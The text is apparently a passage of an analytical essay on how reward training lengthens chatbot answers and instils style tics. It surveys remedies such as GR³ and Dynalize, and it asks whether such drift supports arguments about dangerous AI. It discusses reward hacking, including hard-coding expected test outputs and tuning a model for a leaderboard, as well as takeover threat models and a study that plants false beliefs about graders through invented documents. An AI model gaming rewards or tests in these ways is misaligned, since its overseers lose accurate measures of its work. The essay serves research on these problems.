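Human voters do favour longer answers, at least slightly. Chatbot Arena is a website that shows a visitor two answers from unnamed models and asks which is better. LMSYS, the research group behind it, turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group added terms for style to the calculation, so that the probability of a win for model A over model B became

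$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot z\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $z$ lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two values before rescaling it. A 20-token difference therefore counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. The weights $\gamma$ are estimated from the votes.

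Length had a weight of 0.249, and no formatting feature had a weight above 0.031. If the rescaling gives each difference a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the votes between equally strong models. That preference is mild, but Singhal and colleagues found that reward models can turn a mild preference into a strong bias.

The correction moved some models a long way. The ranks below date from August 2024, and models can share a rank.

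| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Longer answers may win partly because they reason better, in which case the correction also removes some real quality. The columns that correct for only one factor are also hard to interpret separately, because long answers tend to contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

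Arena's operators later observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors. They also tested a correction for sentiment, which they published in April 2025, when the site was called LMArena.

Correcting for style has since become routine. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that its web search ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation, without the style correction, because style had different effects there than in chat. This implies that the corrected version was already the default for chat. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction. In May 2026 it began correcting votes that interrupt an ordinary chat for two biases unrelated to style: one toward the answer on the left, and one toward models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies.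 Scale AI's competing ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

Correcting the ranking doesn't change the votes, so a reward model trained on raw votes can still learn to favour length. Companies can also optimize for the ranking itself. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. Willison also discusses the possibility that companies test dozens of private variants on the site and publish only the best, and he notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well there. Choosing the best of several finished models is best-of-$n$ sampling on a large scale. It could bring each release a little closer to voters' taste without any gradient training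 on the votes, so a trend across releases isn't enough to show that gradient training is the cause.

### Tone and dashes

In March 2026, OpenAI changed the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant, ChatGPT's most widely used model. Users had complained that conversations felt like therapy sessions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut ‘cringe’ replies and improve answer quality*. OpenAI promised fewer "preachy disclaimers", defensive or moralizing openings, and phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." It compared replies from GPT-5.2 Instant and the updated model to show the difference.

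This confirms that a style OpenAI came to regard as a fault had reached a very large number of users. Sample replies don't show how common the phrases were or whether they became more common during training. The cause could be a reward model that favoured reassuring answers or a deliberate policy of caution towards distressed users. Without the reward, the case can't pass even the test for directional drift.

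ChatGPT's heavy use of dashes is a similar case, except that for a long time ChatGPT kept using them even when users asked it not to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid dashes if users requested this in their custom instructions, which apply to all their chats. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* notes that a request typed into a single chat might still fail. ARY News' *OpenAI finally lets users ban em dashes in ChatGPT custom instructions* writes that the problem had puzzled OpenAI "for quite some time". None of these reports dates the first complaints, but the delay was less than three years, because ChatGPT was not yet three years old when Altman posted.

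The fix made ChatGPT follow an instruction, but these reports don't indicate that it changed the model's default punctuation. They also don't link the dashes to any reward. A model could have learned to use dashes from its pretraining text, from examples that annotators wrote, or from a reward model that scored polished prose higher.

### Which habits come to light

Outsiders can usually see a model's habit, or a sign that developers tried to fix it, but not its cause. On 28 April 2026, the day before OpenAI published its explanation, the business professor Ethan Mollick commented on the Codex prompt's ban on goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* recounts that he assumed the model would otherwise mention them a lot. He was right, but he could not have learned from the ban that the cause was a reward for a personality OpenAI had already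 withdrawn.

Developers also correct models before and after release, so public behaviour probably understates the drift that training produces. OpenAI's employees saw the goblins in GPT-5.5 during testing, and Codex users with the instruction in place would have seen fewer of them. A company that catches a habit during training may never report it.

The known habits are the ones people noticed and found funny or annoying. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because a researcher had already seen some. A chatbot's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words, and a few rare ones could easily double in frequency between two releases through chance or changing topics. The 175% rise would therefore be weak evidence by itself, and the case depends on the concentration in Nerdy answers and the audit of the reward. To estimate how often rewards create such tics, a developer would have to count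 every word before and after training and check which changes the reward favoured. Complaints are also a poor guide to faults in the opposite direction, such as overly dense prose, which researchers measured in October 2026.

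## Trials of remedies for verbosity

Developers can act against wordiness by correcting the reward model, adding a length term to the training objective, adjusting each reward after the reward model has scored an answer, or correcting only the evaluation. Most of the interventions that Singhal and colleagues tried in 2023 either left answers longer than at the start or stalled training. At least one later remedy has kept answers at their original length while quality rose.

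Remedies also give a rough test of Yudkowsky's claim that blocking one extreme moves the maximum to another. The test depends as much on which habits remain or appear after a remedy as on token counts.

### Correcting the reward model

Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token works only if the reward model's bias towards length is a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured the shape of the bias before removing it. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small second network sees only the length of each answer and learns to predict the reward model's score from it. The reward model then continues to learn from preference pairs with an extra term in its loss:

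$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the standard Bradley–Terry loss, $r$ is the reward, $\hat r$ is the small network's prediction, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $r$ and $\hat r$. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so the small one keeps detecting whatever length bias remains.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line for short answers and flattened for longer ones, in some cases dipping slightly at the end. According to the earlier mathematics, a reward that flattens like this lengthens short answers but has an optimum below the cap. A straight-line penalty steep enough to cancel the bias among short answers would be too large for long answers, where the bias has levelled off. However, the curve covers only the lengths in the training data, and Gao and colleagues suspected that reward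 models fail mainly on answers unlike those they were trained on.

In the test data, people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so a model could match their choices that often by always picking the longer one. FiMi-RM became less accurate on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and more accurate on the rest, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop to the model no longer using length as a shortcut. That is plausible, but a reward model whose scores can't depend on length may also undervalue answers that are longer because they contain more.

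Using the corrected reward model to choose the best of eight answers, or to relabel preference pairs for DPO, made answers less wordy and improved their results in comparisons corrected for length. Neither use tests the reward model as hard as a long reinforcement-learning run would. Choosing the best of eight moves a model's output distribution by at most about 1.2 nats of KL divergence, which leaves little room to exploit any remaining flaw.

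Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, correct a reward model without retraining it. The last step in such a model is a weighted sum, $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer inside the network. They built pairs of a good answer and a flawed one with the same length and structure, and kept the pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer. For each kind of flaw, the average difference in $h$ between flawed and good answers gives a direction. HARVE then changes the weights to

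$$w_{\mathrm{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $P$ projects onto the flaw directions. At $\alpha = 1$, moving along those directions no longer affects the score, and above 1 it lowers the score. The chosen values ran from 1.1 to 2.5.

The targeted flaws came from legal and compliance answers and included invented authorities and missing caveats. Averaged over eight reward models, the share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher than the flawed one rose from about 62% to 86%. Fine-tuning on pairs of the same kind reached about 70%.

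HARVE is thus a broader remedy than a length correction, and Liu and colleagues also used it to study how length relates to other flaws. They computed a style direction from the difference between the longest and shortest quarters of a set of good answers. The flaw directions overlapped substantially with this style direction (average cosine 0.40, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). But how far an answer moved along the style direction correlated only 0.20 on average with how many extra tokens it had. They conclude that the direction mostly reflects polish, elaboration and confidence.

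The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had matched the pairs for length. Flawed answers averaged only eight tokens more than good ones, and a correlation tends to be low when one of the quantities barely varies. If the conclusion is right, a reward model that no longer rewards length could still reward confident, polished answers. HARVE did not target pairs in which polished writing hides a mistake, and on those pairs four of the eight reward models got worse after the edit and three got better. No one has yet reported training a chatbot against a reward model edited in this way.

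### A length term in preference training

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so in 2024 Park and colleagues put length into the objective. If the objective charges $\alpha$ for every token, the algebra that produced the DPO loss now gives

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

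If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the new term equals 0.5. The preference then has a modeled probability of 62% before training begins, so the pair produces a smaller gradient. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the probability starts at 38% and the gradient is larger. The model therefore learns more from preferences that length cannot explain.

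In Park and colleagues' dialogue run, this penalty roughly halved the final length, but in the later scaling study a length penalty did not stop quality from declining. Zhao and colleagues also describe SamPO, a DPO variant that normalizes per token to counter the arithmetic advantage of long answers in the implied reward.

### Rescaling the reward

In reinforcement learning, the obvious remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. A very short, useless answer then gains as much from its brevity as a short, good one does. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, researchers tried additive penalties of several strengths, and each time length fell quickly and the task reward deteriorated badly. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

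$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell_i / \bar\ell}$$

Here $R_i$ is the original reward of answer $i$, between 0 and 1, $\ell_i$ is its length, and $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers in its GRPO group. With $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, an answer half that long keeps 86%, and one twice that long keeps 60%. Halving an answer of average length therefore raises its reward by 0.11 if its original reward is 1, but by only 0.011 if its original reward is 0.1.

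This protection is incomplete because GRPO afterwards divides by the spread of rewards. If every answer in a group scores 0.1, their rescaled rewards differ only because of length, and the division turns those small differences into full-sized advantages. GR³ protects quality best when a group contains both good and bad answers.

GR³ divides by the average length, so hard questions, which need longer answers, get a larger budget. On hard competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 32.5% with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens, 41.0% under ordinary GRPO and 44.0% with GR³.

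They also tested an earlier penalty that measures excess length relative to the spread of lengths in the group. On easy questions, the answers are all nearly the same length, so a few extra tokens count as a large excess. A model trained with this penalty wrote one line of wrong working and a wrong answer when asked to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees. Its accuracy on a benchmark of easier problems fell as low as 60.5%, compared with 87.2% under ordinary GRPO.

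The researchers set $\alpha$ using a short trial at the start of training. They chose the largest value at which an average-length answer with the group's best reward would almost always keep a non-negative advantage. This gave 0.33 for mathematics and code but only 0.00133 for chat.

The chat experiments trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 400 steps on Chatbot Arena prompts, using an open reward model. The table shows the benchmark score followed by the mean length in tokens. The AlpacaEval scores are win rates corrected for length, but the Arena-Hard-Auto scores are uncorrected.

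| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6, 1,139 | 40.1, 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO | 85.8, 2,374 | 33.9, 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9, 1,377 | 44.1, 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2, 1,171 | 50.2, 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 90.6, 2,343 | 53.5, 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8, 1,178 | 55.8, 765 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto. With GR³, the answers grew by only seven tokens and scored slightly higher than with ordinary GRPO, whose extra 1,165 tokens therefore seem not to have helped its score. If the benchmark's judge gives long answers higher scores, as many language models do, this comparison understates the benefit of GR³.

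This effect is surprising for so small a value of $\alpha$. At 0.00133, an answer twice the average length loses only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. The likely explanation is that the researchers subtracted the score of a reference answer from each raw score and passed the difference through a sigmoid, which flattens at the top. Another point of raw score raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73 when an answer is level with the reference, but adds only about 0.0006 when the answer is seven points ahead.

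The length factor is therefore negligible while answers are still improving, but it can outweigh the remaining differences in the reward model's scores once those scores are nearly at their maximum. GRPO then magnifies the incentive to be brief when it divides by the spread of the rewards, much as it would otherwise magnify a small bias towards length. This would explain why length under GR³ first rose and then fell during training. On this account, GR³ works by making the residual training pressure favour shorter answers instead of longer ones.

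GR³ also worked with pass/fail rewards. On competition problems from 2025, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model started at 39.4% accuracy with about 14,000 tokens per answer. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy to 44.7% and cut answers to about 12,500 tokens, while GR³ raised accuracy to 46.9% and cut answers to about 8,600. Four models trained with other length-control methods scored below the starting 39.4%. On one coding benchmark, GR³ scored lower than ordinary GRPO (41.6 against 42.4) but used about a third fewer tokens.

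The results tables give one figure per model and no range over repeated runs, so gaps of a point or two could be chance, but the differences in length are far too large to be. The researchers measured only length and performance, so the chat models might have acquired some other habit that these benchmarks do not detect.

### Correcting the evaluation

Correcting an evaluation for length can show that a remedy is needed, though it doesn't make any model terser. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the two trained versions of Qwen3-4B are practically tied, at 85.8 and 85.9. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, GR³ raised the model's win rate from 40.1% to 44.1%, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 33.9%. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard-Auto would think that the GRPO run had succeeded and that its long answers were harmless.

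If the corrected score reflects real quality, ordinary GRPO overoptimized Qwen3-4B, because the reward rose while quality fell below its starting level. But the two benchmarks use different prompts, so the correction may not explain all of the disagreement. Qwen3-8B's corrected score rose under ordinary GRPO, so answers can double in length without losing quality.

A corrected evaluation can influence later models if developers use it to choose between training methods or to decide when to stop a run. Like LMSYS's style correction, it may also discount some real quality, and correcting only for length leaves the judge's other preferences in place.

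### New penalties for new habits

The remedies so far target habits that researchers knew about in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method for finding new ones during training. Every five steps, a large language model reviews 32 recent answers and their reward scores, looking for flaws in the answers that scored higher. If it finds the same flaw in answers to at least two prompts, it can add a penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every later answer against the list, and each match lowers the reward by half a point. Dynalize removes a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

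They trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for 200 steps in two roles, mental health counsellor and short-story writer. They measured quality with outside benchmarks scored by another language model. MindEval rates counselling from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100. The table gives the best score during training and the average near the end.

| Task | Reward model only | With Dynalize |
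|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69, then 3.39 | 3.92, then 3.84 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench) | 58.9, then 56.0 | 62.1, then 60.8 |

In both tasks, the runs without penalties ended with higher reward-model scores and lower benchmark scores, which is clear evidence of overoptimization. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, but two other judges gave the same ranking for counselling.

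Style habits also spread further in those runs than the goblins ever did. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. That is close to a boundary solution, because the share of answers with a habit cannot exceed 100%. The reward model never scored the story-writing model's hidden reasoning, but the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

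Dynalize kept adding penalties almost to the end. It wrote 20 for counselling, the last at step 187, and 15 for stories, the last at step 180. Several concerned length directly, such as those for repeated epilogues in stories. Others were for stacked questions, hedged phrasing or dashes between clauses.

Most of the evidence suggests that blocking earlier habits did not cause the later ones on this list. Dynalize could add at most one penalty every five steps, so listing the habits would have taken a long time even if all of them had been present from the start. The counselling model trained without penalties had the same habits, averaging more than four per reply, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. If blocking had caused them, they should have been rarer when nothing was blocked. At least four of the 20 counselling penalties also describe nearly the same fault, an unrequested explanation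 of why a technique works, so the list contains fewer distinct habits than penalties. However, that fault may have kept returning in slightly different forms.

A follow-up experiment comes closer to showing that the maximum moved. Baldo and colleagues made about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the listed counselling habits, and added them to the roughly 30,000 examples used to train the original reward model. The retrained model was about as accurate as the original (78.6% against 78.5%). Training against it without penalties first raised the MindEval score and then lowered it, while the reward-model score kept rising.

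Dynalize wrote 15 penalties when they ran it with the retrained reward model. They describe these as mostly different from the earlier ones, though both lists include stacked questions and long restatements of what the patient had just said. One new penalty was for excessive brevity, in replies such as "Night." that ended a conversation without warmth. The new pairs may have trained the reward model to mark down padding so heavily that it began to favour replies with almost no content. But a penalty needs only two examples, so such replies may have been rare.

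### Prose that is too dense

Pressure for shorter text can also make each sentence harder to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected chats, coding sessions and school essays from nine frontier or near-frontier models and five small open ones, and counted constructions that psycholinguists associate with slow or difficult reading. These included relative clauses without "that" ("the job you hate"), nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), strings of three or more nouns, long distances between related words, and lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one.

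Clark and colleagues compared the models' essays with 2,934 highly rated essays by American students on the same topics. All nine leading models used more inanimate subjects with such verbs and more rare word sequences than the students did. In conversation, most also placed related words farther apart and used more strings of nouns and more clauses without "that" than people do. The human baseline for chat was film and television subtitles, which may be simpler than ordinary written advice.

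To check whether the content required these difficult constructions, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning but changes the wording. Many of the constructions became less common. Machine translation makes most text plainer, so this drop alone doesn't show that the models write differently from humans. Olmo, a family of open models, provides stronger evidence. The effects grew from its base model to the instruction-tuned version and again to the reasoning version, which suggests that later training contributes to them. The study did not test readers.

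Clark and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code rewards correct results but not clarity, while limited space favours compressed language. They link this compression to verifiable rewards because human preferences usually reward longer answers. They could not observe how companies train frontier models, so they tested the mechanism on a small model.

They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. The reward was 1 for a correct, properly formatted sentence, minus $\lambda$ for each token. Most of the events allowed two correct sentences of different lengths, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". For a short form $s$ and a long form $l$ that differ by $\Delta$ tokens, the usual formula for the optimum becomes

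$$\log \frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(l)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)} + \frac{\lambda \Delta}{\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model uses each form half the time and the short form saves one token. With $\beta = 0.04$, the experiment's setting, the short form's share at the optimum is 56% for $\lambda = 0.01$, 68% for 0.03 and 92% for 0.1. When $\beta$ is zero, any positive $\lambda$ keeps pushing the model towards the short form for as long as training lasts.

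The results followed this pattern across three seeds for each setting. With the KL penalty, the preference for short forms grew gradually as $\lambda$ increased. Without it, every positive $\lambda$ led to the short form in over 98% of choices for both trained alternations involving "that". People choose between these forms according to context, for example by keeping "that" when the following words are hard to predict. With neither penalty, the share of short forms wandered, ranging from 0% to 100% depending on the seed, but even the smallest length penalty moved it consistently toward short forms. The researchers had left out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, so the near-total preference did not result from that division magnifying small differences.

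The habit spread to similar constructions that were not in the training data, such as "so that" and "sure that". Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted toward its shorter form. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only without the KL penalty. Another had little room to change because the starting model already preferred the short form. The remaining two did not change, even though their short forms save two tokens and the shorter possessive saves only one. The model had therefore not learned a general rule to save tokens wherever possible.

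### A new extreme or an overcorrection

The runs without a KL penalty reached a boundary solution, since a form used in over 98% of choices can hardly become more common. They also resemble the case described in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes. The reward counted correctness and tokens but not ease of reading, and use of the optional "that" fell almost to its minimum. However, sentences with and without "that" are both correct English, so reaching the minimum is not very harmful, and a KL penalty was enough to keep the model further from it.

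The model in these runs had no verbosity problem for the length penalty to fix, and the penalty rewarded excessive brevity. The runs therefore do not show a maximum moving after someone blocked it. A penalty that is too strong, or has nothing to balance it, can overshoot in any kind of engineering. The overshoot is avoidable, since GR³ held Qwen3-8B's length almost constant while the benchmark scores improved.

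Ordinary tuning also seems the better explanation for the frontier models. They use dense constructions more often than people do, but far from always, and the amount differs between model families. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to difficult reading. In eight of them, the 95% intervals did not overlap. The comparisons are not independent, because several features come from the same texts, and what Anthropic changed between the two models is unknown. Still, a fault that shrinks from one release to the next looks more like a setting that developers can adjust than an extreme that training must produce.

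The retrained reward model in the Dynalize study is the best evidence for a moving maximum, because quality fell again after the researchers trained against the known habits. Even there, it is unclear which faults were new and which were already present but unlisted. Researchers could settle this by training the same model with and without a remedy, using several seeds, and searching both sets of answers for every habit that became more common. Habits that grew only with the remedy would be good candidates for new extremes.

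## Whether the pattern carries over to dangerous optimization

An argument from wordy chatbots to dangerous AI needs four premises:

1. Training on a graded proxy moves behaviour in the direction the proxy rewards.
2. The movement continues until something stops it.
3. More capable systems, which have more options, end up at stranger extremes.
4. Some of those extremes are catastrophic.

The experiments on length strongly support the premise about direction. On Stack, answers grew when the reward model favoured length and shrank when balanced preference pairs removed that bias. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward that favoured them. Some growth had other causes, such as how GRPO and PPO average over an answer's tokens, but these only make the proxy's contribution harder to measure. Few people on either side would dispute the premise about direction, since reinforcement learning would be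 useless if it were false.

The premise that the movement continues until something stops it is nearly true by definition. It matters only if nothing stops the movement before the result is bad by the designers' standards, and the evidence for that is mixed. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, answers grew almost to a cap the engineers had chosen, and Baldo and colleagues' counselling model got worse while its reward rose. But the RLCD answers stopped well short of their cap, and GR³ held Qwen3-8B's length almost constant while the model's benchmark scores improved. As the mathematics showed, a reward that levels off or a strong enough KL penalty can stop the movement early.

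Verbosity offers little evidence on whether more capable systems reach stranger extremes. The longest possible answer fills the length cap whichever model writes it, so a more capable model might reach that limit sooner but can't reach a stranger one. The few comparisons across model sizes don't support the premise either. Gao and colleagues found that quality peaked at about the same point for a model five times as large, and in the later DPO study the smallest model deteriorated fastest.

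Yudkowsky's claim is about systems that become able to take new kinds of action. An agent that had learned to value smiles might please people in ordinary ways while it was weak, and start making molecular smiley faces only once it could. None of the length experiments gave a larger model an action that a smaller one lacked.

Verbosity gives no evidence about whether some extremes are catastrophic. The length cap limits how bad an answer can be, and a reader can always stop reading. How much harm an extreme does depends on what the proxy leaves out and on what the system can do in the world. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes reward functions that mix things people want for their own sake with things they want only as a means to something else. Length is sometimes a means to thoroughness, and a chatbot that treats it as an end wastes a few minutes of someone's time. An agent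 that treated money or access to computers as an end could do far more damage, but we can't estimate how likely that is from token counts.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so evidence for the early ones can raise its probability only by a limited amount. Suppose someone gives the premises probabilities of 80%, 60%, 40% and 50%, each assuming that the ones before it are true. The conclusion then has a probability of about 10%. If the evidence on verbosity raised the first two probabilities to 99% and 75%, the conclusion's probability would rise to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but whatever numbers are used, someone who doubts the premises about capability and catastrophe will still doubt the conclusion, however many experiments on length they read.

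### Training processes and planning agents

The biggest difference between verbosity drift and the classic argument is what does the optimizing. Yudkowsky's cauldron machine compares plans before it acts, whereas a chatbot in a GRPO run only writes answers, which the training algorithm then compares.

*Two notions of a goal* draws the same distinction between the optimization that shapes an agent during training and the optimization the agent does when it chooses actions. If training has a cut-off, only the second kind continues after deployment. People keep learning all their lives, so both kinds happen in them at once.

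Calling the training process an optimizer is still reasonable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) uses "optimising" a proxy to mean running a search, such as stochastic gradient descent, that produces a sequence of candidate policies (ways of choosing what to do). The search doesn't have to reach even a local optimum. In this sense, the runs that lengthened answers all optimized a proxy, whether or not they came near its maximum.

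Gradient-trained language models and planning agents fail in different ways. A chatbot with fixed weights doesn't grow wordier as more people use it, whereas a planning agent keeps searching for as long as it runs. Training can strengthen only behaviour the model has already tried, a limit that a planning agent doesn't have. A length penalty becomes part of the model's reward and changes its behaviour gradually, but a planning agent that knows about a rule can look for a way around it before acting.

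Evidence about training therefore applies to planning agents only if training produces such agents. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lays out and then criticizes the usual argument for existential risk, which begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. She lists three reasons people give for this claim: such systems are likely to be valuable, for example commercially; training may produce them even when nobody intends it; and "coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goals becomes more strongly goal-directed over time. A chatbot's verbosity supports none of these reasons, because a chatbot can write too much without having a goal.

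### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Even a planning agent might not plan to get reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward is not a trained system's optimization target, a claim *Two notions of a goal* also discusses. His argument covers methods such as PPO, in which reward directly adjusts how likely the system is to repeat its actions.

A robot might earn a reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which were mostly about trash, bins and how to move an arm. Later the robot may discover that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button. By then its habits steer it towards trash, and it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button. If its goal is to put trash in bins, it has no reason to press the button, because doing so would mainly train it to press buttons instead.

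Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He argues that selecting systems for high reward doesn't guarantee a reward optimizer, because it selects equally for anything that accompanies high reward. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet most people care about many other things too. Some theorems do guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require far more exploration than any real system can do, since a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

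Verbosity drift fits this account well. Park and colleagues' DPO model was trained without a grader, yet its answers still grew longer. The goblin case is subtler. If the model had mentioned goblins to earn reward, the mentions should have appeared only under the Nerdy prompt, but they spread beyond it, as one would expect of a habit.

Critics reply that Turner's argument concerns the model's goals, while the training algorithm searches for models that score higher. It will select padding, or anything else that raises the score, whatever the model's goals are. Verbosity supports this reply too, because a network with no goals could still end up at the length cap if each slightly longer answer scored slightly higher.

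However, this kind of selection can directly strengthen a catastrophic action only if the model takes that action, or something close to it, during training. Training could still lead to catastrophe indirectly. It might strengthen a mild habit that becomes dangerous in a new setting, or it might produce a planner that works out the catastrophic option for itself. The spread of goblins beyond the Nerdy prompt makes the first route easier to believe, at least for a harmless habit. The second raises the earlier question of what planning agents pursue.

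Turner has since conceded that his argument is weaker for language models. His robot had no concept of reward while its habits were forming, but a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about its grader may be present from the start, and training may strengthen them along with everything else that precedes a high score. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. In his view, most of what people call reward hacking, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of making the program work, is not reward optimization.

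Some critics think that those who draw this distinction concede too little, and that reward hacking shows that language models pursue reward. Outputs alone can't show whether they do, because a model that pads its answers out of habit may write the same text as one that pads them to get a higher score from a grader.

### Breeding as an analogy for training

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares also compare training with evolution, but they conclude that developers shouldn't expect to get the goals they train for, because evolution selected purely for reproductive fitness and produced people who use contraception. In January 2026, a critic of this argument proposed selective breeding as a closer analogy. Breeders choose the environment and the traits they select for, just as developers choose the training tasks and the rewards. Dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol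 than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

On this view, gradient training should do even better than breeding because it adjusts every weight on every example, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. A language model can also represent an idea such as human welfare, which a genome can't, although representing an idea doesn't guarantee acting on it. The critic concedes that a superintelligent dog might replace its owners with others who loved it and played with it more, which would be a case of edge instantiation.

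Verbosity drift weakens the most hopeful part of the analogy, that developers control what they select for. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT reward model favoured length, though no one designed it to. Similarly, dog breeders who selected for flat faces produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe. So even if training is more like breeding than like natural selection, it can push a trait further than is good for anyone. The analogy does support a narrower hope, that people who see such a fault can start selecting against it.

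### A test for models that work for their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish a habit from an attempt to please a grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, change what a model believes its grader prefers and then check whether its behaviour changes to match. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour does.

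Telling the model about the grader in a prompt isn't reliable, because models can treat such claims as suspect. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tune the model on invented academic papers, news articles and textbook passages that present the claim as true. For example, the documents might describe graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over longer for-loops.

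If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have concluded that users like comprehensions, or the documents may simply have brought comprehensions to mind. To rule out these explanations, the documents also describe another authority with the opposite preference. This is either the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European Union regulation, which serves as a control because the model should have little reason to care about it. A second copy of the model reads documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is

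$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as the use of comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is the opposite feature. The first term is how often the model shows $f$ when it believes the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers $\neg f$. The second term is how often it shows $f$ when those beliefs are reversed. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A general tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates and cancels out. A negative gap means the model follows $D$'s preference over $G$'s. A gap of zero could mean that it ignores both or gives them equal weight.

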